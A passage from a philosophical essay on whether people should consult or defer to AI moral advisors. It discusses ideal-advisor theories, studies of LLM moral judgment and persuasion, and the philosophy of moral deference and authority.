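The objection applies more strongly to a predictor the further the predicted self is from the actual person. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of the future Freds who had learned so much and rejected so many of his people's beliefs. His idea of distance partly answers this, since a volition should have less influence the harder it is to explain to the actual person. This is close to Rosati's test of whether the improved standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person look for it. The daughter can easily accept what she would want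 after visiting the home, but she might find no meaning in what she would want after a thousand years of study.

Sobel's objection raises a different problem, because an AI has only reports of what lives are like. It may have read thousands of accounts by carers and nurses, but it has never sat up all night with a frightened parent. One commenter on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* complains that Sobel treats the advisor as if it were human, for example by worrying that it might go mad. This is a fair reply to the worry about madness, and perhaps to the worry that memories of one life would spoil the next, but it doesn't address the limits of reports.

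How much an AI misses depends on what the daughter wants to know. Records can show how people's sleep, eating and falls change after they move into a home. She is less likely to learn from them what it will be like to drive away after the first visit. Reports are also uneven, because people with advanced dementia write far less about it than their relatives do. But her doctor and her social worker have the same problem, since nobody recovers from advanced dementia to describe it to them. If relying on reports disqualified an AI advisor, it would disqualify most human advisors too.

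An example faces this problem less directly, because it only has to act, not compare every life open to the daughter. But if it has lived none of those lives, she can learn little from its conduct about what either choice would be like for her.

In his comment, Yudkowsky also argues that living a life doesn't always make someone its best judge. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him heroin now. He would prefer it to judge his possible future experiences by his present values. Likewise, a daughter who had nursed her father for ten years might think it the only decent way to live, and it would be hard to tell whether her view came from insight or habit. Yudkowsky's suggestion deals well with heroin, but it means using someone's present values to judge whether those values should change,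 and the same difficulty arose with the tactless friend.

Sobel's worry that an advisor might despise a limited life applies surprisingly well to the father. When he was healthy, he reasoned and remembered much better than he does now, which made him in some ways an ideal advisor to his later self. But he judged life in a care home when he had a great deal to lose. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to count a loss as 2 to 2.5 times as important as an equal gain, and he would have the improved judge value outcomes themselves, using an accurate model of how the actual person would experience them.

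A predictor built this way might predict that the father, as he now is, would enjoy the garden and the company and would soon stop asking to go home. This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't cancel the daughter's promise, because she made it to the man he was at the time. It also wouldn't settle how much her own sleep should count against his wishes. Even if the predictor were perfectly accurate about what each of them would want, his better self and hers could still disagree.

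One participant in a forum discussion of Sobel, *Against utilitarianism sobels attack on judging*, suggests doing without imaginary informed selves. If informed people want certain lives because those lives contain fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, an advisor could look for these things directly. The AI could then estimate how much company and freedom the father would have in each place. But it would still have to weigh company against freedom, which the informed selves were meant to do.

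### Why a good detector can be unlike its user

Enoch's paper is about philosophical theories, not software, but his comparison with a watch suggests that an AI's unlikeness to people isn't a defect in itself. People can use a watch to tell the time even though it is nothing like them. If there are facts about what the daughter should do that don't depend on the AI, all that matters is how reliably it detects them.

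A subjectivist can say much the same. She thinks the relevant facts are about what the daughter wants or would want, and something very unlike the daughter might be good at discovering them. This also applies to the artificial moral advisor. Whether an option satisfies the daughter's principles doesn't depend on what the software reports, so there is an ordinary reason to give the software better information.

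The argument doesn't support using an AI as an example. An AI can give the daughter useful information without resembling her, but its conduct is evidence about what she should do only if it resembles her in the ways that matter to the choice.

When an AI predicts what a better self would want, Enoch's question applies to that better self. The AI may be right about what the improved daughter would want, but we can still ask why the actual daughter should care. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation starts from everything people care about, including their moral arguments. It would also reach any moral truth so evident that anyone with an open mind would accept it, though he doubts there is one.

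If the proposal only provides evidence of what is valuable, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser think, it avoids Enoch's complaint. Yudkowsky's text is less clear. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more and had grown up further, and "call it the right answer". He may mean that this reply is his best evidence, which would avoid the complaint. But if he means that nothing else could make an answer right, he needs to explain why growing up in this way improves people's answers and doesn't just change them.

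### How good AI moral judgments are

An AI's reliability is partly an empirical question, and several recent studies compare AI moral judgments with people's. Most of them measure how good the judgments seem to readers or how closely they match people's judgments, not whether they are correct.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. But undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference in ratings to style.

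*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

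Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, controlled more carefully for style and memorization. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after the model's release. They recruited 187 people: 100 online participants, 69 business students, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None knew who had written what.

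Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and they rated GPT-4's 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. That difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. Others saw both answers and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The experts in this second group chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were only 11 of them, too few to conclude much about experts in general.

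#### Finding what matters

Readers may recognize a well-written answer without noticing what it leaves out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore asked raters about separate skills, such as picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and noticing missing information. In their first experiment, 590 raters compared answers from six models with answers from members of the public, using 12 stories from earlier research. No model did worse than the public on any skill. The best model, GPT-4o, would beat the human answer about 58% of the time at picking out morally relevant features.

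The second experiment used 12 new stories that left out morally loaded words and hid the important features among irrelevant details. It also added answers from professional philosophers. This time the 586 raters judged three of the six models worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the human answer only about 41% of the time.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any skill. This could mean that knowing a lot of moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday cases, or that ordinary raters don't recognize what philosophers add. The researchers had picked the best of several answers for each story, so the public's answers were also better than average.

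The second experiment is closer to the daughter's situation, because she will tell the AI about her father's new carpet, her brother's divorce and the parking at the care home, and nobody will have marked which details are important.

Newer models seem less easily distracted. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated conversation. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. A much smaller model fell to about 0.61 or below in several conditions, so the test can detect failures.

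The extra material did often change how many features a model listed. As the researchers accept, stability also doesn't show that an answer is correct. For example, a model could consistently overlook the daughter's promise.

#### Knowing the considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, come closest to asking whether wider knowledge improves judgment. They used MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models had scored poorly when they wrote ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to list points, as the philosophers had, and used another model to check how many of the philosophers' points those lists covered. The table shows the weighted percentage covered across 100 dilemmas.

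| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists also included considerations that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the philosophers, the philosophers' lists left out 2.26 times as many points from the lists of 11 larger models as the models' lists left out from the philosophers'. An AI could therefore be very useful to the daughter by listing things she hasn't thought of.

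The four small models in the table covered almost as many of the philosophers' points as the three large ones, but their ordinary answers were much worse. Knowing which considerations are relevant is evidently not enough to produce a good answer. Zhu and Lazar attribute part of the low scores to the benchmark, since 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke its rule about generality, and rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. That is a good reason to think better of the large models, but it doesn't explain why the small ones did so much worse on the same criteria.

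A model that lists the right considerations may still give unstable verdicts. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The daughter's description of her week will contain plenty of emotional text, though some of it will be relevant.

#### Agreement and correctness

Other studies measure AI's agreement with the public. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research by Matthew Grizzard that compared two older ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

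Even perfect agreement with people would not show that a model was right. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes. *Position* (2026), a review of tests of AI moral reasoning, finds that existing benchmarks mainly test whether models reproduce the range of human values, and rarely test whether they can apply moral principles correctly to a particular case.

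None of these results directly measures correctness, because there is no agreed list of right answers to cases like the daughter's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A reliable imitation of good judgment would still be good evidence, so such an AI could still be useful as a detector, but the imitation may fail in cases unlike the ones it learned from.

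Predictions about people's better selves are easier to test, at least when the better self is close to the actual one. Researchers could ask an AI what a hundred carers would want after visiting two homes, talking to other families and sleeping properly for a week. They could then arrange for the carers to do these things and ask them what they wanted. If the AI had predicted the answers better than the carers' friends or the carers themselves, the daughter would have a good reason to ask it before Friday.

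## Following moral advice that one cannot check or understand

An AI that passed tests like these would deserve some trust as a predictor of what people want once they have rested and learned more. But it might also tell someone that an act is wrong for reasons she can't follow, even after it explains them. Patients who know no biology still have good reason to take their doctors' advice, but philosophers disagree about whether people also have good reason to take moral advice they can't understand.

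Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because someone else makes it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguished two forms of it. A student who accepts a history professor's view about which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did. McGrath calls this impure deference, and it seems harmless. Deference is pure when both people have the same facts and one trusts the other's moral judgment more. In her example, a man has considered the facts about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine, but he stops because his wife says it is immoral. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says that his wife told him eating meat is wrong. This sounds strange, but it would not seem strange for him to turn left because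 his wife has a better sense of direction.

Most deference to an AI would be at least partly impure, because the AI would usually know more facts than its user. It might know so many more that nobody could tell whether the user was deferring to its factual knowledge or to its moral judgment. If the AI has read everything about pigs and the user has read two articles, they may disagree because of facts the user hasn't come across or because they weigh a pig's suffering differently.

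### How often the more reliable judge is right

Suppose the man asks an AI instead of his wife. Suppose also that whether it is wrong to eat meat is one of many yes-or-no questions with a true answer, and that he gets 70% of such questions right while the AI gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to go wrong on a question because the other has, we can multiply these figures to find how often each combination occurs:

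| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Man right | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Man wrong | 0.27 | 0.03 |

They disagree on 34% of the questions (0.27 + 0.07), and the AI is right on about 79% of those (0.27 / 0.34). When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time (0.63 / 0.66).

Whether his errors and the AI's are independent matters less than one might expect when the man is deciding whom to believe. If the AI goes wrong only on questions that he also gets wrong, it is right every time they disagree. If it goes wrong only on questions that he gets right, it is right in 75% of their disagreements. In either case the AI must be right more often than he is when they disagree, because its lead of 20 percentage points can come only from questions that it gets right and he gets wrong.

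Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. If the AI's mistakes are all ones that the man makes too, the answers they agree on are right only 87.5% of the time, not 95%. An AI that learned about morality from human writing could easily share his mistakes in this way. For the same reason, a second AI that learned from the same writing may add little to the first one's opinion.

The calculation also assumes that the man knows how reliable he and the AI are on the kind of question he is asking. An average over all questions can mislead him. He may be right 95% of the time about how to treat his old friends, while the AI is right 90% of the time on every kind of question. When they disagree about his friends, the AI is right only about 32% of the time (0.045 divided by 0.14), so he should usually trust himself.

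Finally, the calculation works only if the moral question has a true answer. McGrath believes there are objective moral truths, but some of her opponents can use the calculation too. She points out that if a procedure determines moral truths, such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, some people will carry it out better than others. A subjectivist can likewise say there is a fact about what the man would want if he were better informed. But if some of his informed selves would eat meat and others would not, there may be no true answer for the AI to find, in which case "right 90% of the time" would mean nothing for that question.

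### Enoch's argument from moral risk

David Enoch had criticized theories that give an ideal judge constitutive authority, but he was much friendlier to experts who detect moral truths. He is the best-known defender of moral deference, which he argues for in *A defense of moral deference* (Enoch 2014). *Moral Deference* summarizes his argument in its abstract. Other things being equal, people ought to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and relying on someone with better moral judgment sometimes reduces that risk. Deference is therefore sometimes permissible, and it can even be admirable or morally required.

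This is a strong argument when the figures are known. The man gets 30 of every 100 questions wrong when he relies on his own judgment, but only 10 when he relies on the AI. The extra mistakes may harm someone else. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen has reservations about deference but agrees that refusing to rely on a better-placed judge can be reckless.

Minimizing the risk of wrongdoing is not always the same as doing what the expert thinks permissible, however. Suppose the man believes that eating meat is wrong and the AI tells him it is fine. On the original figures there is still a 21% chance that he is right. If nobody does wrong by eating lentils, he takes no moral risk by remaining a vegetarian, even though the AI is probably correct. Enoch's principle gives him a reason to use the AI's opinion in estimating the risk, but it gives more support to following the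 AI's prohibitions than to using its permissions. (Yudkowsky reached a similar rule by another route when he gave puzzling warnings more weight than puzzling recommendations.)

Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. He attributes this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments, which concern particular good or bad things, not goodness or badness in the abstract. A man who gives up meat only because an AI tells him to may want very much to avoid wrongdoing, whatever it turns out to be, and feel nothing for pigs. His lack of concern for the pigs is a shortcoming in his feelings, but he would not correct it by ignoring the AI and eating meat.

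### Hills on moral understanding

Alison Hills thinks that the person who defers lacks something more than the right feelings. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from others but argues that they do not usually gain moral understanding in this way. On her view, understanding why something is wrong consists largely in a set of abilities. Suppose that factory farming is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small benefit. Someone who understands this can, in the right circumstances:

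- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that it is wrong (or probably wrong) from the facts about suffering
- draw the right conclusion about a similar practice from similar facts
- find the right explanation when she knows only that factory farming is wrong
- find the right explanation for a similar wrong.

An AI can tell someone that factory farming is wrong because it causes suffering. That person could remember this and still have no idea what to think about keeping dolphins in small pools. The ability to judge new cases comes with practice, like the ability to ride a bicycle.

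Hills argues that understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases and allows them to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change only because someone told her it was right. Her motives may be good, but she isn't responding to what makes honesty right, so Hills thinks her action is right but not morally worthy.

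Even an AI with all of these abilities might fall short by a different standard. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience is important to moral understanding. An AI that explains wrongs fluently and applies its explanations to new cases might still miss what people learn by being wronged. But its record would be the best evidence of whether missing this made its judgments worse.

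The value of understanding gives the man a reason to think further, but little reason to disregard reliable advice in the meantime. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes this objection to Hills. If the man ignores the AI, he still doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, and he doesn't know that it is wrong either.

Hills largely allows for this. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it except in the most obvious cases. Jones thinks he should have accepted the judgment of the women around him. Hills also thinks some people should practice making their own moral judgments, while others should find someone to tell them what to do. The latter, like Smith's squash player, may do worse by copying a better person.

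Robert Howell objects to deference because of its effect on character. His paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* imagines a service that answers moral questions as easily as a search engine answers factual ones. He grants that people who would otherwise do wrong might almost always have reason to defer. But he argues that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and habits fit together, and that a belief borrowed from the service may not connect with the rest. Someone who defers may know that he should help the needy and feel no inclination to do it. Hills answers that the connections can form later, and that a true belief is a sensible place to start.

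### When borrowed beliefs should become one's own

Knutzen argues that it is generally worse to sustain a moral belief by deference than to form one that way. If someone tells you that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, it may be reasonable to believe her. But it would be disappointing if twenty years later you still had no other reason for believing it, whereas it would be fine to still rely on her for facts about the foxes' mating habits.

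He adds that even the initial deference should meet a real need. A person who has to give a care home a decision by Friday has a better excuse for deferring than someone who has years to think about whether to eat meat. He also recognizes that reflection takes time people could spend on other moral aims, and that some people can't reflect well.

This position seems the most sensible one for ordinary advice, but it leaves a problem if the person can never understand the AI's reasons. In that case, even twenty more years of thought wouldn't make the borrowed belief her own. Knutzen doesn't make the value of thinking for oneself depend on reaching the truth, so he could still ask her to reflect. But if she keeps reaching the wrong answer, she has to choose between acting on her own conclusion and continuing to defer. When the decision affects other people, the risk to them seems a good reason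 to keep deferring, provided she knows that the AI is more reliable.

Davia and Palmira suggest in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference looks suspicious because people usually defer to someone no better placed than they are. If so, deferring to an AI with a better record would be much less worrying, though the person deferring would still need some way to find out about that record.

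### McGrath on finding a moral expert

A person who knows nothing about meteorology can tell which of two forecasters is better by seeing whether it rains, and she can find a good shoemaker by wearing the shoes. McGrath thinks there is usually no comparable check in ethics. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about many moral questions. To decide which of them is more reliable, most people have to use their own moral judgment, and the reliability of that judgment is part of what they want to check.

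The earlier figures show how misleading this can be. If the man marks the AI's answers against his own, he will mark 66% of them correct. An AI that was right about everything would score only 70%. An independent judge no better than he is would score 58%, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy when judges form their opinions separately. But an AI that worked out what he believed and repeated it would score 100%.

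Pierson, one of the interviewers, also noted that people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose experts who share their mistakes, so the people who most need an expert are the worst at finding one. Someone with a terrible sense of direction doesn't have this problem, because she can tell whether her guide got her to the station.

Singer proposed signs of expertise that don't depend on agreement. A moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts and has time to think. Current AI systems would do well on this list. McGrath objects that a good undergraduate would too, and that philosophy professors who meet all five conditions disagree about many moral questions. Some of them must be wrong. The conditions may help rule out bad judges, but they don't support a figure such as 90%.

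McGrath does think people can get some evidence. If you and a friend have often disagreed, and you have usually come round to her view after more experience and reflection, you have a reason to think she is right about what you disagree on now. Jeremy Bentham was early to take animals' suffering seriously and John Stuart Mill was early to defend women's rights, and McGrath accepts that a series of such successes also counts in favor of a way of thinking. Researchers could test an AI similarly by training it only on writing from before the abolition of slavery and seeing what it concluded. They would have to judge its answers by present-day opinion, but at least the AI would not have been trained on that opinion.

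Hills is less worried, because a person only needs an advisor who is right about the question at hand. That may be enough to identify a wise friend, but it helps less with an AI whose answer surprises everyone, because nobody has experience of that question to compare the answer with. Shemmer requires that someone the person reasonably trusts could see the justification. That requirement would also exclude such an answer, unless the trusted party could be another AI, which would need its own track record.

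In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) also objects that deference can leave a person unable to give reasons for his moral views, which we expect people to be able to do. She uses Enoch's distinction between transparent evidence, which shows why a moral view is true, and opaque evidence, which indicates only that it is true. If the man's only evidence is the AI's verdict, his evidence is opaque and he can't give such reasons, even if he has gained real knowledge from the verdict. Such evidence doesn't seem worthless, but he would struggle to use it to justify his conduct to anyone who didn't already trust the AI.

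### Raz's test for authority over action

A person might have good evidence that an AI is right without being obliged to follow its advice. Joseph Raz's account of practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains when she would be obliged. He thought that the normal way to show that someone has authority over her is to show that she would comply better with the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

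A pilot landing in fog has strong reasons to avoid other aircraft. She can't see them and the controller can, so she will do better by following his instructions. She will also do better if she doesn't weigh each instruction against her own sense of where the other planes are, because that would bring back the mistakes the controller is there to prevent. This is why Raz holds that a directive replaces other reasons.

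He made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An AI might be better than a woman at predicting which of two men she would be happy with. That wouldn't mean she should marry the man it named, because part of the value of the marriage is that she chose him herself.

If the man in the example knew that the AI was right 90% of the time, it would pass the first part of Raz's test on questions where he was right only 70% of the time. It might fail on questions about his friends, so its authority would vary by subject. Raz's exception would protect many of the man's choices about his own life, but it seems a poor defense for bad decisions that harm others. The landlord in an earlier example may value deciding for himself whether to evict a family, but it is hard to see why the family should suffer for the sake of his independence.

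Hills, by contrast, holds that thinking for oneself is especially important in moral matters. The two views are compatible if the landlord first follows good advice and then tries to understand it. Passing Raz's test also wouldn't give an AI a right to force him to obey or to punish him for disobeying, even if he has excellent reasons to obey. Himma's point that being smarter than people confers no right to direct them is a good reason to be careful here.

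Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the corresponding view about belief, which he calls AI Preemptionism. It holds that the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons for believing something. Lange thinks familiar objections to this kind of trust are more serious with AI, because its workings are opaque, its authority can reinforce itself, and its mistakes often come without warning signs. He prefers to treat its output as one reason among others.

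The man would be 90% confident in the AI's verdict if it replaced his own, and 79% confident if he counted both verdicts as evidence and they disagreed. Either way, he would follow the AI if he knew nothing else. But if he notices that the AI has confused his brother with his cousin, on Lange's view he can take this into account at once, whereas a rule of replacement would first need an exception for mistakes he can spot. Lange's view is therefore safer for someone using an AI that makes strange errors, though Lange admits that it is demanding in practice.

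### What people want from a moral advisor

People's attitudes to AI advice also change with the amount of control it takes from them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to fill in a questionnaire about their values. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma:

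- One recommended the option that the participant's values favored, and appealed to those values.
- One recommended the same option but appealed to the competing value.
- One appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option.

Participants choosing an advisor to ask picked the last of these 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the advisor that shared only their decision and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. They may have wanted someone who took their concerns seriously and could still show them another way to act. This is some evidence that people don't just look for confirmation, though the researchers inferred each participant's favored option from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the other one.

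The researchers then described new tasks in which participants could consult an advisor, have it draft a message for their approval, or let it act on their behalf. Preferences shifted toward the advisor that shared both the decision and the reasons. Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, and participants may have refused because they feared mistakes or because they wanted to decide for themselves, which is the only one of the two reasons that would be an instance of Raz's exception.

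Other experiments have measured whether people follow the advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, with or without an argument, and then judged whether to make the sacrifice. Some knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a moral advisor. The advice influenced their judgments even without an argument. The researchers concluded that this influence was due to the difficulty of the dilemma rather than the chatbot's ability to argue.

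*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, reports a different result. Unexplained AI recommendations swayed people less than the other kinds of influence tested, but recommendations with reasons swayed them about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Perhaps people facing a single agonizing choice will accept any recommendation that settles it, while reasons have more chance to matter across a larger set of dilemmas. Even in this study, participants may not have understood the reasons. The researchers suggest that an explanation might work partly by making the AI seem more human.

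### Whether conviction certifies the advice

Discussing the advice with the AI helps only if good advice is more convincing than bad advice. If the man talks to the AI for an hour and ends up convinced that eating meat is wrong, he seems to be relying on his own judgment again, but bad advice might have been just as convincing.

Suppose the AI's advice is right 90% of the time and convinces 80% of people, whether or not it is right. Advice that has convinced someone is still right 90% of the time, so the fact that it convinced him is no further evidence that it is right. If the advice instead convinces 80% of people when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, advice that has convinced someone is right about 95% of the time (0.72 divided by 0.76). How much evidence a person's conviction provides depends on how well he can resist bad arguments from this advisor.

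The best evidence about AI's persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

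The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

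The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. With them, it made about 12. Across the groups, persuasion was closely related to the number of claims, and less closely to the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

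These conversations were about policy, and the AI's task was to persuade people of an assigned position. An advisor that is trying to help may do better. But the results count against the idea that people can verify moral advice by seeing whether it convinces them. People missed errors even in factual claims, which they could have looked up, and moral claims are harder to check.

The fourth experiment also found effects on behavior. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control conversation, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on policy attitudes faded more slowly, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decline doesn't show that people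 never saw a good reason for their new opinion. Those who saw one for themselves might be expected to keep more of the opinion, but people forget good reasons too.

### Telling persuasion from seeing a reason

Hills's list of abilities suggests a better test than conviction. After the man's talk with the AI, someone could ask him about a case they hadn't discussed, such as eating oysters, which may not feel anything. He will be able to explain why oysters might be different if he has grasped that suffering was the reason, but not if he has merely absorbed the conclusion. It would be best to ask him a month later, without the AI, so that he has to work out the answer himself.

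This test would show whether he had a reason of his own, but not whether it was a good one. A man whom an AI had persuaded that only intelligence matters could skilfully apply that principle to pigs, oysters and newborn babies. Hills avoids the problem by definition, since on her account nobody can understand why something is wrong if it isn't wrong. In practice, he would have to notice that his principle has appalling implications for babies, and so use moral judgments that the AI had not given him.

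An AI could help people do this. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that people can gain moral understanding through testimony if speaker and listener cooperate. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) contrasts AI that judges in people's place, which might let their moral faculties waste away, with AI that assists their deliberation. It recommends exposing people to reasoning that is both correct and convincing, in order to improve them morally and not just help them follow principles they already hold. That is a good aim, but the persuasion experiments suggest that people will have trouble telling when convincing reasoning is incorrect.

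In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that Claude may reach unusual ethical conclusions but wants it to have a strong default of behaving in conventional, expected ways. If Claude comes to see further than people in ethics, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. This would give Claude evidential authority at most, because people would still have to accept its arguments before acting on them.

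The constitution also forbids manipulation and treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. That rule would cover flattery and hidden pressure, but perhaps not the persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI mainly supplied a great deal of information, a method it could have disclosed without embarrassment. Anthropic's policy also has a drawback if some moral truths are too hard for people to follow. Dialogue would then fail even when Claude was right, and people would keep making mistakes that deference could have prevented. That drawback seems worth accepting while nobody can independently measure how often an AI is right about such things, because the people it was advising couldn't tell if it was confidently wrong.
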